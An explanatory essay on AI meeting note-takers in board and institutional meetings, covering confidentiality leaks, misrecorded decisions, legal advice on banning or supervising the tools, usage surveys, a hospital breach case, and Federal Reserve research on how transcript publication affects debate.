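# How AI meeting assistants should handle confidential deliberations and disputed records

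## What AI note-takers do in institutional meetings

An AI note-taker is software that records or transcribes a meeting and summarizes it with a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some note-takers join a video call as an extra participant. Others are built into Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, or run on a phone or a small recorder on the table. A recap and a to-do list can arrive seconds after an hour-long call, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026). The wider term "meeting assistant" also covers AI agents that answer questions about meetings, send follow-ups or attend in someone's place.

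Boards, councils, hospitals, universities and law offices hold meetings whose decisions bind other people, and some of what members say there has to stay among them. A summary of such a meeting can cause a leak by giving confidential information to someone who has no right to it. It can also report a false decision, meaning one that the members never made or made differently.

### An invented example: the hospital board

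Suppose that the board of a hospital meets for an afternoon with an AI note-taker running. The hospital is invented, but the situation is ordinary. Four things happen:

1. The board votes 5 to 2 to close a clinic.
2. A budget discussion ends when someone says "let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance". One member later says that this settled nothing.
3. The board hears its lawyer on a lawsuit.
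4. The chief executive leaves the room, and the board discusses the chief executive's pay in camera.

By default the software sends its summary to everyone on the invitation, and that includes the chief executive.

An in-camera session is a part of a meeting that only named people may attend; many US boards call it an executive session. Legal privilege prevents an opponent from demanding a client's confidential communications with a lawyer as evidence. Waiver is the loss of that protection, typically because the client shared the communication with an outsider. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. *Governance minutes and the rise of AI*, a Canadian legal commentary on Mondaq, warns that those documents may include AI records of a board meeting.

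### From speech to record

AI note-takers need audio of the meeting. On a video call, the platform already has it. In a physical room, a single device can pick up everyone. Microsoft says the screen in a room with its meeting equipment shows that an assistant named Facilitator is listening, then displays the notes after a few minutes. People who can see the screen can object, but they may not get that chance with a portable recorder. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) describes devices that fit in a pocket, record offline and upload the audio later, so an organisation can block every note-taking bot from its calls and laptops and still not stop a member from using their own recorder.

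Confidential matter is easiest to protect at this point, because words that were never captured cannot reach anyone afterwards. At the hospital, someone must remember to stop the recording before the lawyer begins and check that it is off when the chief executive leaves. Google lets any participant from the host's organisation stop its note-taker, "Take notes for me", at any time, unless host controls are on, in which case only hosts and co-hosts can. Stopping a note-taker does not remove what it has already captured. Microsoft says that when someone turns Facilitator off in Teams, the notes already taken stay where they are. If a member notices the software ten minutes into the pay discussion, turning it off protects only what is said from then on. If nobody restarts the recording later, the summary will omit whatever the board decides next.

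Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The software cuts the sound into very short slices, and a neural network works out the most probable words from the sounds and the surrounding words. It is sometimes wrong. *Jones Walker on Proper Use of AI Note-Taking Tools*, by two partners at the US law firm (Najder and Loring, 2026), gives the example of "doesn't matter" coming out as "does matter". A lost negative can reverse a decision, and the resulting sentence still reads smoothly. Speech recognition also creates a risk of leaks, because the audio is often sent to the vendor's computers for processing. ABC News reported that users often do not know where the data ends up or how long it is kept, and that some companies resell it or train their AI models on confidential transcripts.

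The software must also identify who is speaking. If every participant joins from a separate device, the login supplies the name. If nine people share one microphone, the software has to group stretches of speech by voice and then match each group to a person. Many note-takers do this by computing a voiceprint, a profile of someone's voice that is roughly comparable to a fingerprint. Voiceprints are also sensitive data, because they can give access to things like bank accounts. If the software confuses two members during the clinic vote, the count of 5 to 2 stays correct, but the record may name the wrong person as an opponent of the closure. It also matters a good deal whether the record attributes the budget remark to the chair or to a visitor from the finance office.

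Next, a language model receives the transcript, with instructions about length and layout, and writes a summary. The result depends on whether the talk amounted to a decision, which the words alone may not settle. From "let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance", a model can easily produce "The board approved the lower budget figure", which drops the condition and turns a remark into a resolution. A summary can therefore report a decision that nobody made, even when every word of the transcript is correct. Najder and Loring add that sarcasm, jokes and first impressions can end up in a summary as if the speaker had meant them literally, and that models sometimes generate content that was never part of the meeting. Mondaq also mentions a bias towards the comments of more senior participants.

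Some products now try to show how firm an outcome was. Google is testing a "Decisions" section, in English only, that marks each outcome as Aligned, Needs Further Discussions, Disagreed or Shelved. These labels improve on a bare list of decisions, but none fits the clinic vote, where the members disagreed but the board still made a decision. The budget remark could plausibly be marked Aligned or Needs Further Discussions, and the finance department would act differently depending on the label.

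Summarising also creates a confidentiality problem, because it puts everything discussed that afternoon into one document. The lawyer's view of the lawsuit may appear two paragraphs below the clinic vote, and anyone with access to the file can read both.

After the meeting, the note-taker emails a summary. Google's January 2026 notice, *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings*, lists three options that administrators have for who gets the notes: all invited guests, invited guests within the organisation, or only the host and co-hosts. The default is invited guests within the organisation, and administrators can lock the choice so that hosts cannot change it during a meeting. Google defines invited guests as the people on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended. So if the hospital used the default setting and nobody stopped the note-taker, the chief executive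 would receive notes of the pay discussion without any security breach. The list of recipients comes from the calendar invitation, which does not reflect a need for secrecy that arises during the meeting. The email contains a summary as well as a link to the full notes, so the chief executive would still have the summary if someone later closed the document.

Other products share less by default. Stony Brook University's *Sharing Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summaries* describes a Zoom set-up in which only the host gets the summary at first. The host can edit or delete it before sharing it, or switch to automatic sharing with all invitees. The host-only default gives one person the chance to catch both leaks and wrongly recorded decisions. It works less well if the chief executive's office set up the meeting.

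The last step is storing the notes, which also makes them searchable. Google saves them in the organiser's Drive folder, subject to the organisation's retention policy. In Teams, according to Microsoft's *Intelligent recap*, a meeting with both recording and transcription leaves one copy of the transcript in the organiser's Exchange Online account and another in OneDrive, so anyone who wants to delete the transcript must delete both. Microsoft also has an option, announced in 2026, to produce an AI summary without saving a transcript or recording. The summary stays in the organiser's OneDrive for 120 days unless an administrator changes the period. With this option, the board keeps no word-for-word text that an opponent might demand in discovery, but members who disagree about the budget remark also have no transcript to check the summary against.

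Deleting the transcript may soon matter less. Microsoft (2026) is developing a "meeting memory" file from which Copilot, its AI assistant, could answer questions about a meeting after the transcript has expired, or when nobody saved one. As of early November 2026, the company planned to release it in January 2027, with a setting for how long the file lasts. Someone at the hospital could then ask, long after the meeting, what the board had decided about the budget. If the file misstates the decision, Copilot will probably repeat the error, and by then few people will remember the exact words.

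### Notes, transcripts and minutes

AI note-takers do not produce minutes, which are the official record that the body itself reviews and approves. Notes are whatever a person or a program wrote down about a meeting, and they have no official standing. A transcript is a word-for-word text of what people said, made by machine or by hand. Najder and Loring compare calling an AI summary "minutes" to calling a rough draft a "contract", because the name does not make the draft binding.

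By long custom, minutes record what a body did, not everything its members said. The hospital's minutes might fill a page. They would record the motion to close the clinic and the 5 to 2 vote. They would also record that the board received legal advice on the lawsuit, but not what the advice was, and that it discussed executive pay in closed session. The secretary would ask the chair what the board had meant on the budget item, and the members would see the answer in draft before they approved it. A transcript of the same afternoon would run to dozens of pages and, if nobody stopped the recording, would include the lawyer's frank estimate of the chances of losing.

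Minutes leave so much out partly because they may be used against the board. Najder and Loring explain that they are typically among the first documents a regulator or litigant requests when challenging a board's decision. A single agreed account gives an opponent few stray sentences to quote. Minutes also usually avoid naming who raised which concern, so that members can argue freely and nobody can later set one director against another. Review by directors and lawyers catches misstatements and helps keep privileged advice out of the record. These reasons come from lawyers who advise organisations, and a patient of the closed clinic might read the same minutes and wonder what the board was hiding.

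Minutes of this quality take time and money, and Najder and Loring accept that many organisations document routine meetings poorly or not at all. Without an AI summary, a small charity run by volunteers may have no record. Najder and Loring see benefits there, and in uncontroversial meetings generally, provided that someone checks the text. They advise turning the tools off for executive sessions because they worry that a recorder inhibits debate and that litigants could use a stored transcript to contest the official account. Sharing a lawyer's advice with a vendor's software may also put legal privilege at risk, and US courts have begun to rule on this question.

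### Assistants that answer, act and attend

The newer products do more than summarise. In a Teams meeting, Microsoft's Facilitator writes notes that all internal participants can watch and edit as they appear, answers questions in the meeting chat and lists key decisions. A preview version also creates and updates tasks on request, and tags absent people in the chat once others have mentioned them several times. Tagging is helpful in a project meeting, but if a board has asked the chief executive to leave while it discusses their pay, it could alert them to the discussion. Facilitator cannot read an agenda that has a confidentiality label with encryption, but that label does not cover what people say in the meeting.

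Zoom moved in the same direction in June 2026, when it began selling ZoomMate, an agent that searches past meetings, chats and connected business systems, then updates records, creates tasks and drafts messages. *Zoom、AIチームメイト「ZoomMate」を一般提供 会議から業務実行まで自動化* (さとまさ, 2026) covered the launch for the Japanese technology site ASCII. Such an agent can act on a wrongly recorded decision before anyone has read the summary. For example, if the record wrongly shows that the board approved the lower figure, the agent can create a task to cut the budget.

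Other features serve people who miss the meeting. Zoom's "Follow the meeting" gives absentees a transcript and summary tailored to them. *Zoom、会話から業務完了までつなぐ新基盤「Unified Context Layer」を発表* (さとまさ, 2026) reports that Zoom announced it in October 2026 as part of a set of products due for release by January 2027. In a survey by the software directory Software Finder, reported in *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (Lazarus, 2025), three in ten respondents admitted to skipping a meeting and relying on AI notes. Najder and Loring point out that if an absent director sends an unapproved note-taker to a board meeting, the organisation may end up with two conflicting summaries, and the director may be unable to correct the errors in either because they were not there.

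### How common the tools are

In July 2026 the firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned a survey of 500 employed adults in the United States. According to KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*, 33.4% said an AI note-taker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 people whose meetings had included a note-taker, 34.7% said someone always asked their permission first, and a quarter said nobody ever had.

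The figures for boards are higher, but they measure something broader. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which drew on 531 governance professionals and closed on 1 June, found that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 69% in 2025. Of the directors who used AI, 53% used it to write or clean up minutes. Among nonprofit directors, minutes were the most common use, at 71%. These figures presumably include people who paste typed notes into ChatGPT, so they do not show how many boards use AI to record their meetings. OnBoard sells software to boards and has an interest in their worrying about alternatives to it, but Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a similar increase. Of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months,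 compared with 66% in September 2025.

The people who keep the official record seem to know much less about it. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey run in March and April with the Society for Corporate Governance, mostly reached corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. At public companies, 71% of them did not know whether their board had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months, and 47% said their company did not expressly support its use in board work. Both surveys can be right if directors are using the tools without telling the secretary. About half of the public companies (51%) had no AI policy or guidance for the board, 28% had guidance on the security, confidentiality or privilege of board materials, and 8% had set any expectation that a person would check the AI's output.

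## The view that people must control the record

The law firms and professional bodies that advise boards broadly agree that a person must decide what goes into the official record. Usually that person is the corporate secretary, the officer who keeps the board's records. They disagree about whether software may help. Cooley, a US law firm, tells boards to keep AI note-takers out of their meetings. Others would let the software write a draft, as long as the secretary corrects it, the board approves it and someone then destroys the raw notes.

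Both camps want someone who can be held responsible for the record. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm IQ-EQ administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, says the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). McEnteggart was talking about AI directors, but the same is true of an AI secretary.

### The case for a ban

Cooley GO, the firm's advice site, last reviewed its page on the subject in June 2026. Cooley accepts that AI note-takers are useful in many business settings, but concludes that they "should not be used in the boardroom". It gives six reasons:

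- Board meetings involve highly sensitive information, and even business-grade products may not protect it well enough.
- The software may take sarcasm, an off-the-cuff remark or a deliberately vague statement literally.
- Recording a lawyer's advice may endanger legal privilege.
- Directors may speak less freely.
- A detailed or inaccurate record may help someone who sues or investigates the company.
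- Software lacks a human note-taker's discretion about what to leave out.

In the hospital's budget item, "Let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance" may be deliberately vague because the chair wanted to move on without forcing a vote. A summary that makes the remark precise would undo that choice.

Discretion is the most important of the six, because it concerns what minutes are for. In Cooley's *AI Note-Taking*, Broc Romanek, who writes on governance for the firm, says that "Human note-takers know what not to include" and compares the software to a court stenographer with no filter. Suppose that during the clinic debate a director says, "I never believed those patient numbers anyway." An experienced secretary might write that the board questioned the patient numbers, and the director's exact words would appear nowhere. If an AI note-taker is running, the secretary can still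 write the same sentence in the minutes, but the remark stays in the transcript, which makes the secretary's discretion less effective.

Leaving things out also reflects how boards make decisions. The Queensland Audit Office in Australia advises against recording what individual directors contributed, because resolutions belong to the board as a whole. Mondaq's Canadian commentary suggests that noting "robust discussion" and that several questions were asked can be enough to show that directors were engaged. Discretion sometimes calls for more detail, though. The same commentary recommends fuller minutes for contentious matters and says that directors have a right to get their dissent recorded. The two members who voted against closing the clinic might insist on that, and software that always shortened the discussion would serve them badly too.

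The claim that AI does not know what to omit will probably weaken as the software improves, because an organisation can instruct a model to write in the style of minutes and leave out who said what. The claim that recording creates an extra document does not depend on the model's skill. But human secretaries' notes are extra documents too, and they differ from a transcript mainly in how much they contain. Microsoft's option to produce a summary without saving a transcript reduces the difference further.

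Under a ban, the hospital's secretary would write the minutes in the traditional way and could ask the chair during the meeting whether the board had decided anything on the budget. The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries, tells minute-takers in *What are minutes and why do we need them* (2024) to ask for clarification during the meeting and to stand firm on accuracy. No official recording of the pay discussion would exist, so no software could email it to the chief executive. All of this assumes a competent secretary, whom a small charity may not have.

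### The case for supervised drafting

Supporters of supervised drafting accept most of Cooley's list of risks. Another law firm, Clifford Chance, wrote in *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (January 2026) that such concerns "should not preclude the use of Gen AI tools entirely", and that companies should weigh them against the benefits. The Canadian commentary on Mondaq notes that no law forbids using AI to help with minutes. Australia's institutes for directors and governance professionals have issued a joint statement on the subject. MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute* concludes from it that people must apply enough oversight and judgment to preserve the minutes' value as evidence.

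Their best argument is that boards already know how to handle rough notes, since secretaries have always worked from them and then got rid of them. The law firm Freshfields describes earlier guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute that secretaries should keep their notes at least until the chair signs the minutes. Under that guidance, it may be better on balance to destroy the notes afterwards, because the approved minutes are the legal record and the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of keeping the notes. Burns, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *AI Notetaking in the Boardroom*, would treat an AI transcript like directors' own notes, which it is good practice to destroy once the board has approved the minutes. On this view, the danger comes from treating an AI draft as more than rough notes.

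Some bodies already work roughly this way. Members of the UK Caldicott Guardian Council, which is concerned with the confidentiality of health information, agreed to record a meeting to help with note-taking and to delete the recording once the notes were written (*Council Meeting* minutes, 2025).

On 9 November 2026, the Chartered Governance Institute returned to the subject with *Digital Boardroom Governance*, its guidance for boards, trustees and company secretaries. The guidance starts from the number of records that one online meeting can now produce: a recording, a transcript, chat messages, an AI summary, a list of actions and several versions of the board papers. The institute asks who owns the transcript, whether boards should record at all, and which account is authoritative if the recording, the transcript and the approved minutes differ. It generally holds that directors' duties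 have not changed with the format of the meeting, so a digital meeting needs the same confidentiality and accountability as one held in person. The guidance covers every stage from planning who attends to deciding how long to keep each record.

Ten days later, Clifford Chance updated its own advice, drawing on the institute's guidance and its own experience. *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) treats AI transcripts and summaries as temporary aids and only board-approved minutes as the official record. It recommends that companies put this in a written policy. UK law requires companies to keep board minutes for at least ten years, and without such a policy someone might argue that the AI summary is also a record they must keep.

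### The procedure, step by step

The advisers differ in details, but their recommendations fit together into one procedure, which begins before the meeting, when the organisation chooses a tool. Debevoise's *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025), from a US law firm, tells companies to confirm with the vendor that the data stays confidential and is not used to train AI models, that the vendor's staff cannot see it, that the vendor does not share it except in specially agreed circumstances, and that the vendor has effective security. Clifford Chance adds that a feature on an approved platform is not automatically allowed in every meeting. The written policy should name the person in charge of the tool and the agenda items for which it must stay off or needs special approval.

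Next, the people in the meeting need to know about the tool, and in some places they must agree to it. Debevoise notes that some US states require everyone's consent to a recording, and recommends notice and a chance to object everywhere. Burns and colleagues, who write about Canadian law, say that where consent is necessary, it must be informed. Participants should be told that an AI tool will be used, why it will be used, where their personal information may go, and sometimes whom to ask about it. The automatic pop-up in a video call may not tell them all this. Consent can cover future meetings, so the hospital's directors could agree once for the whole year, as long as the facts stay the same, but the visiting lawyer would have to be asked separately.

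During the meeting, someone must switch the tool off for closed items. Bond, Schoeneck & King, a US law firm, apply this to both the board and individual directors, since a director's own assistant may also be transcribing. *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes* (Philip-Katyal, 2026) would have directors disable or remove every AI-enabled device before they discuss legal or other sensitive advice. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Notetakers Quick Guide* recommends that pension trustees divide the agenda into sensitive and ordinary items beforehand. The hospital's two closed items are consecutive, so the secretary would need to switch the tool off only once. Clifford Chance wants the person in charge to have authority to stop the tool when a legal matter comes up unexpectedly, and suggests a standing agenda item as a reminder.

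Automatic sharing should be off before the meeting starts, so that the draft goes only to the person who will work on it. Clifford Chance also advises companies to check recurring invitations and to consider separate invitations for people who attend a single item. At the hospital, both measures would help prevent the chief executive from receiving notes of the pay discussion.

The secretary then reviews the draft. Burns and colleagues would let AI produce a first draft at most. Clifford Chance tells reviewers to look for plain mistakes, omissions, remarks credited to the wrong person and lost context, and to check the software's list of actions before relying on it. Debevoise wants the secretary to review the text before anyone else receives it, and then to adopt it as accurate, complete and fit for purpose. So the secretary would have to find out what the board meant by the budget remark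 before circulating a draft. Many countries require employers to inform or consult workers' representatives about major changes, and Clifford Chance warns that a record which wrongly reports a decision affecting staff could trigger those duties while the board is still weighing its options.

The board approves the minutes at its next meeting. Closed items need separate treatment, because the chief executive will probably read the ordinary minutes. The Canadian commentary recommends a separate record of the in-camera session, which the board approves at its next in-camera session. A closed session is still a formal meeting at which the board can make decisions, so leaving it unrecorded would be a mistake. If the hospital's board set the chief executive's pay that afternoon, the decision should appear in the separate record. For legal advice, Clifford Chance suggests an annex marked as privileged,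 but cautions that the label does not create privilege and that a business decision based on the advice is not itself privileged.

Finally, someone deletes the recordings, chat messages and action lists, as well as the transcript and summary. Clifford Chance warns companies not to assume that the software does this automatically. The University of Exeter's *Meeting recording guidance* makes the chair responsible for setting a retention period and ensuring disposal. If members still disagree about what they decided, deletion removes evidence that could help settle the dispute. It can also be unlawful, because a company that expects litigation must suspend routine destruction of anything that may be relevant. The hospital already has a lawsuit, so if the note-taker captured the lawyer's advice, the hospital might have to keep that part of the transcript until the case ended, with access restricted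 to protect privilege. In the UK and the EU, the chief executive could also ask for personal data in a transcript of the pay discussion. Turning the tool off for the legal advice and the pay discussion avoids both problems.

For closed items, a ban and supervised drafting differ little in practice, because even advisers who allow AI in the boardroom generally want it off, or at least tightly restricted, when a lawyer speaks or the board discusses someone's pay. The two sides disagree mainly about ordinary business, such as the clinic vote and the budget.

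### When members use their own tools

A ban works only if everyone in the meeting follows it, so Cooley's Romanek suggests regularly reminding directors, managers and auditors that they may not take notes on their own phones or laptops, with or without AI.

Directors use AI that their organisations did not provide. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) surveyed board members in early 2026 for *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*. Publicly available services such as ChatGPT were by far the most common type of tool, at 82%. Some 43% paid for an individual account and 40% used a free one. Note-taking and documentation was among the leading uses, at 39%. The survey reached 777 board members, according to NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, but it circulated partly through LinkedIn groups and a board software company, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

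These figures do not show that directors are secretly recording meetings, because "note-taking and documentation" could mean tidying up typed notes afterwards. In the Corporate Board Member survey that Morrison (2026) describes in *AI*, US directors most commonly used AI to learn about technical topics, prepare for discussions, compare their company with others and summarise board papers. McEnteggart likewise told Birchall that, for now, AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. Pasting a confidential paper into a chatbot is itself a leak, but it does not create a second record of what people said.

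More than four in five of the Norwegian board members had no formal AI guidelines, and 54% of the directors in Morrison's account said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI, so many directors who use their own tools are breaking no rule. Among the Norwegians who did have guidelines, 93% reported staying within them. This is some evidence that directors would obey a ban, although people may be reluctant to admit breaking guidelines, and the guidelines were not necessarily bans.

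Even 93% compliance may not be enough, because it takes only one person to record a meeting. If each of the seven members who voted on the clinic had a 93% chance of obeying a ban, independently of the others, the chance that all seven obeyed would be about 60%. This is only a rough illustration, since most breaches of an AI policy would not involve recording a meeting, but it shows why a ban needs better compliance than most office rules.

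Organisations do little to check whether directors use unapproved AI tools. When Deloitte asked public companies how they managed this risk, a third had no specific measures, and only 6% monitored or audited company devices or accounts. Another 42% had technical controls such as watermarks and limits on copying, which protect documents but cannot stop a phone from recording a conversation.

A breach can happen without anyone deciding to record a meeting. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a physician who left a hospital in June 2023 but stayed on the invitation list, under a personal email address, for a regular online meeting about liver patients. In September 2024 the physician installed Otter.ai, an AI note-taker the hospital had never approved, on a personal device. The tool found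 the meeting in the physician's calendar, joined it and recorded a discussion of seven patients. The hospital found out when the tool emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that such a tool can join a meeting, transcribe it and share the transcript without direct action by its user.

An up-to-date invitation list would have prevented the breach. A reminder at the start of the meeting would not have reached the physician, who was not there. The commissioner's office also recommended a compulsory online lobby, where the host must admit each participant by hand. That would help keep out bots, but it would not stop someone from recording with a hidden device.

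Supervised drafting faces the same danger, since providing an approved tool does not by itself remove unapproved ones. It may reduce the temptation to use them, because a director who can rely on a good official draft has less reason to make a private one. When asked what they needed, the Norwegian board members put secure, approved tools and clear guidelines ahead of training. But the survey did not test whether providing an approved tool changes what directors do, and a director who wants a personal record of the pay discussion cannot get one from the approved tool if it is switched off.

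### When supervision lapses

Supervised drafting depends on someone remembering the switch and someone reading the draft. The evidence on forgotten switches is mostly indirect. In the Ontario case, the participants carried on while an unapproved tool recorded them. The hospital later told staff to check the participant list and remove such tools before discussing patients, which also depends on people remembering. A lobby is safer because the bot stays outside if the host forgets to act.

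Boards can arrange their note-takers in the same way. Bond, Schoeneck & King advise them to consider turning off any default setting that transcribes every meeting. If the tool is normally off and the hospital's secretary forgets to start it, the board loses a convenient draft, but if it is normally on and the secretary forgets to stop it, the chief executive may read the pay discussion. Holding closed items on a separate video call without the note-taker would give the same protection. Squire Patton Boggs advise trustees who capture sensitive material by accident to consider whether they have a data breach to report.

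Deletion may not repair the mistake. The Ontario hospital asked everyone who had received the email to delete it. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 replied that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recorded information, but got no reply, and the commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked the company directly. An organisation with an approved tool and a proper contract would be in a stronger position, but it would still have to find every copy people had received.

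There is less evidence on whether secretaries and boards read AI drafts carefully. Few public companies in Deloitte's survey had set an expectation that a person would check AI output, and only two of the 11 private companies that answered had done so. Secretaries may check every line without a written rule or ignore a rule that exists, so these numbers do not measure how often boards have approved drafts that nobody read properly.

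The board's vote is a weak safeguard against a careless secretary. It may come weeks after the meeting, when members can check the draft only against their memories, and "The board approved the lower budget figure" sounds plausible. Members who have already read the AI summary may remember it better than the discussion. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because nothing on the page shows that the words "subject to finance" are missing.

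Checking the draft against the transcript would catch that omission, but not an error in the transcript. To catch that, the secretary needs a source that did not come from the software, such as a few handwritten lines recording each motion, the vote count and any conditions. These notes would also cover the items discussed while the tool was off. Taking them uses up some of the time the AI draft was supposed to save.

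## The view that a fuller record serves everyone better

Short minutes protect board members from having their words used against them, but they do less for people who were not in the room. A director who missed the hospital's meeting can learn from the minutes that the board voted 5 to 2 to close the clinic, but not why, and a clinic patient may not learn even that much. Supporters of a fuller record want to serve these readers. They also argue that directors may need to prove that they took care, and that a page of resolutions is weak evidence of it.

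### Objections that votes do not show

The hospital's vote at least shows that two members disagreed. Many bodies prefer to settle their differences beforehand and vote unanimously, so a record of votes makes them look more united than they were.

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee is one of the few bodies where researchers can compare what members said with how they voted, because it publishes its votes and transcripts of its discussions. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but disagreed about 30% of the time when they discussed short-term interest rates. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found a similar gap over a longer period, from 1970 to 2008, when 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7% dissent in the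 formal votes. A record of the votes alone would have left out most of the objections.

Those objections can matter later. If the clinic's closure goes badly, the next board will want to know whether anyone predicted the problem and what answer they got. A summary could give the objections without naming who raised them, which would help the next board but not a member who wanted credit for the warning.

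### What a court may infer from silence

Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, have treated the absence of a topic from board minutes as evidence against directors. In the best-known case, ice cream made by Blue Bell caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, and three customers died. A shareholder sued, arguing that the directors had failed in their duty to oversee the company. A lower court dismissed the claim, but in June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* and let the case continue.

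Delaware gives directors a lot of freedom in how they oversee a company, but the US law firm Skadden (2019) explains that they must still make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and compliance. The shareholder said that Blue Bell's board had no such system for food safety. According to another law firm, Troutman (2019), the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process requiring managers to keep it informed and no regular schedule for discussing the subject.

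Omissions from the minutes supported these allegations. Managers had received reports of listeria at some plants, but the minutes "revealed no evidence that these were disclosed to the board" (quoted in Food Safety News, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, 2019). The minutes also gave no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. The directors replied that government inspectors already visited the plants. The court rejected this defence because following regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

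The court was deciding only whether the shareholder's allegations, if true, supported a claim, and it did not find that the directors had broken their duty. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) cautions that the ruling did not greatly change the law. Even so, the ruling shows how short minutes can hurt a careful board. Suppose the hospital's directors spent half an hour discussing the risks to patients before voting to close the clinic. If the minutes record only the motion and the vote count, and a patient is later harmed, the directors will have trouble proving that they discussed those risks.

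This is a good argument for better minutes, but a weaker one for transcripts. Two sentences in the minutes saying that the board received the listeria results and asked managers for a plan would have helped Blue Bell's directors, if true. If the board never discussed listeria, a transcript would only have proved that more firmly. That might lead directors to oppose recording, and shareholders and customers to insist on it.

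### Public bodies and official AI tools

The argument for openness is strongest when a body acts for the public. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) notes that citizens whose representatives decide behind closed doors may suspect them of neglecting the public's interests. In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 aims to make federal bodies decide in public.

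Central banks differ in how much of their deliberations they publish. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve released both minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the European Central Bank released neither. The two European banks later became more open, though the European Central Bank still did not plan to publish full transcripts.

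Detailed records used to be expensive because someone had to type them. The UK government's Incubator for AI built Minute, an AI tool that transcribes meetings and drafts summaries in formats that public servants use. It chose 25 councils for a trial in 2025, and 22 took part throughout. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that transcribing a meeting cost £0.50 and that running the tool cost less than £3 per user per month. Some of the more than 400 people who tested Minute said it halved the time they spent on notes, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. The councils rated their likelihood of recommending Minute at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

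These results come from users' own estimates, and they concern time and satisfaction rather than accuracy. The trial also had practical problems, including poor audio, outages and staff who struggled with the software. Forty-one percent of the councils needed more than a month to complete internal checks on matters such as data protection.

Minute has so far helped casework more than public debate. When the government announced the trial, it suggested Minute could speed up the work after planning committee meetings, Local Government Lawyer reported. Councils did try it in committee meetings, but the Local Government Association found an especially clear use in social care, where researchers counted more than 40 situations in which social workers had to fill in long forms or reports. In July 2026, *Building Local Transcribe for local government*, published by the ministry responsible for housing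 and councils (MHCLG), introduced a successor that will start with housing teams. A better record of an interview with a homeless family may be very useful to the family and the council, but residents can't learn from it why councillors approved a new road.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The main objection to fuller records is that people speak less freely when others may later read their words. The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Seven governors and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks take part in its discussions, but only 12 of these 19 participants can vote at any one time.

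Since the 1970s, staff had taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed staff erased them afterwards. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and kept a copy in the archives. Most members discovered this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could reasonably expect it to publish future ones too. It formally committed to doing so in February 1995.

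Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress against publication. He said that if members had to worry that half-formed ideas would become public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The event was what economists call a natural experiment, because it changed one important condition without the researchers' involvement and surprised most of the participants. It left transcripts of people who thought they were speaking privately, and then of many of the same people when they knew the public would read their words.

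Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage coded whether each member agreed with his proposal during the discussion. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts.

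Something else might have made members more agreeable in those years, so Meade and Stasavage also looked at the votes. The committee had always published its votes, so the new policy gave members no reason to vote differently, and their voting did not change. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote in favour. Both results suggest that publication made them hold back.

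Iaryczower and colleagues estimated the size of the effect, counting a disagreement whenever a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among presidents. The comparison covers 1970 to 2008 and controls imperfectly for changes in the economy.

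### More conformity and better preparation

Hansen and colleagues asked whether publication also had benefits. People who know that others will judge their work may prepare more carefully, which economists call the discipline effect. They may also avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect. Researchers who count only disagreements will detect the conformity effect but miss the discipline effect.

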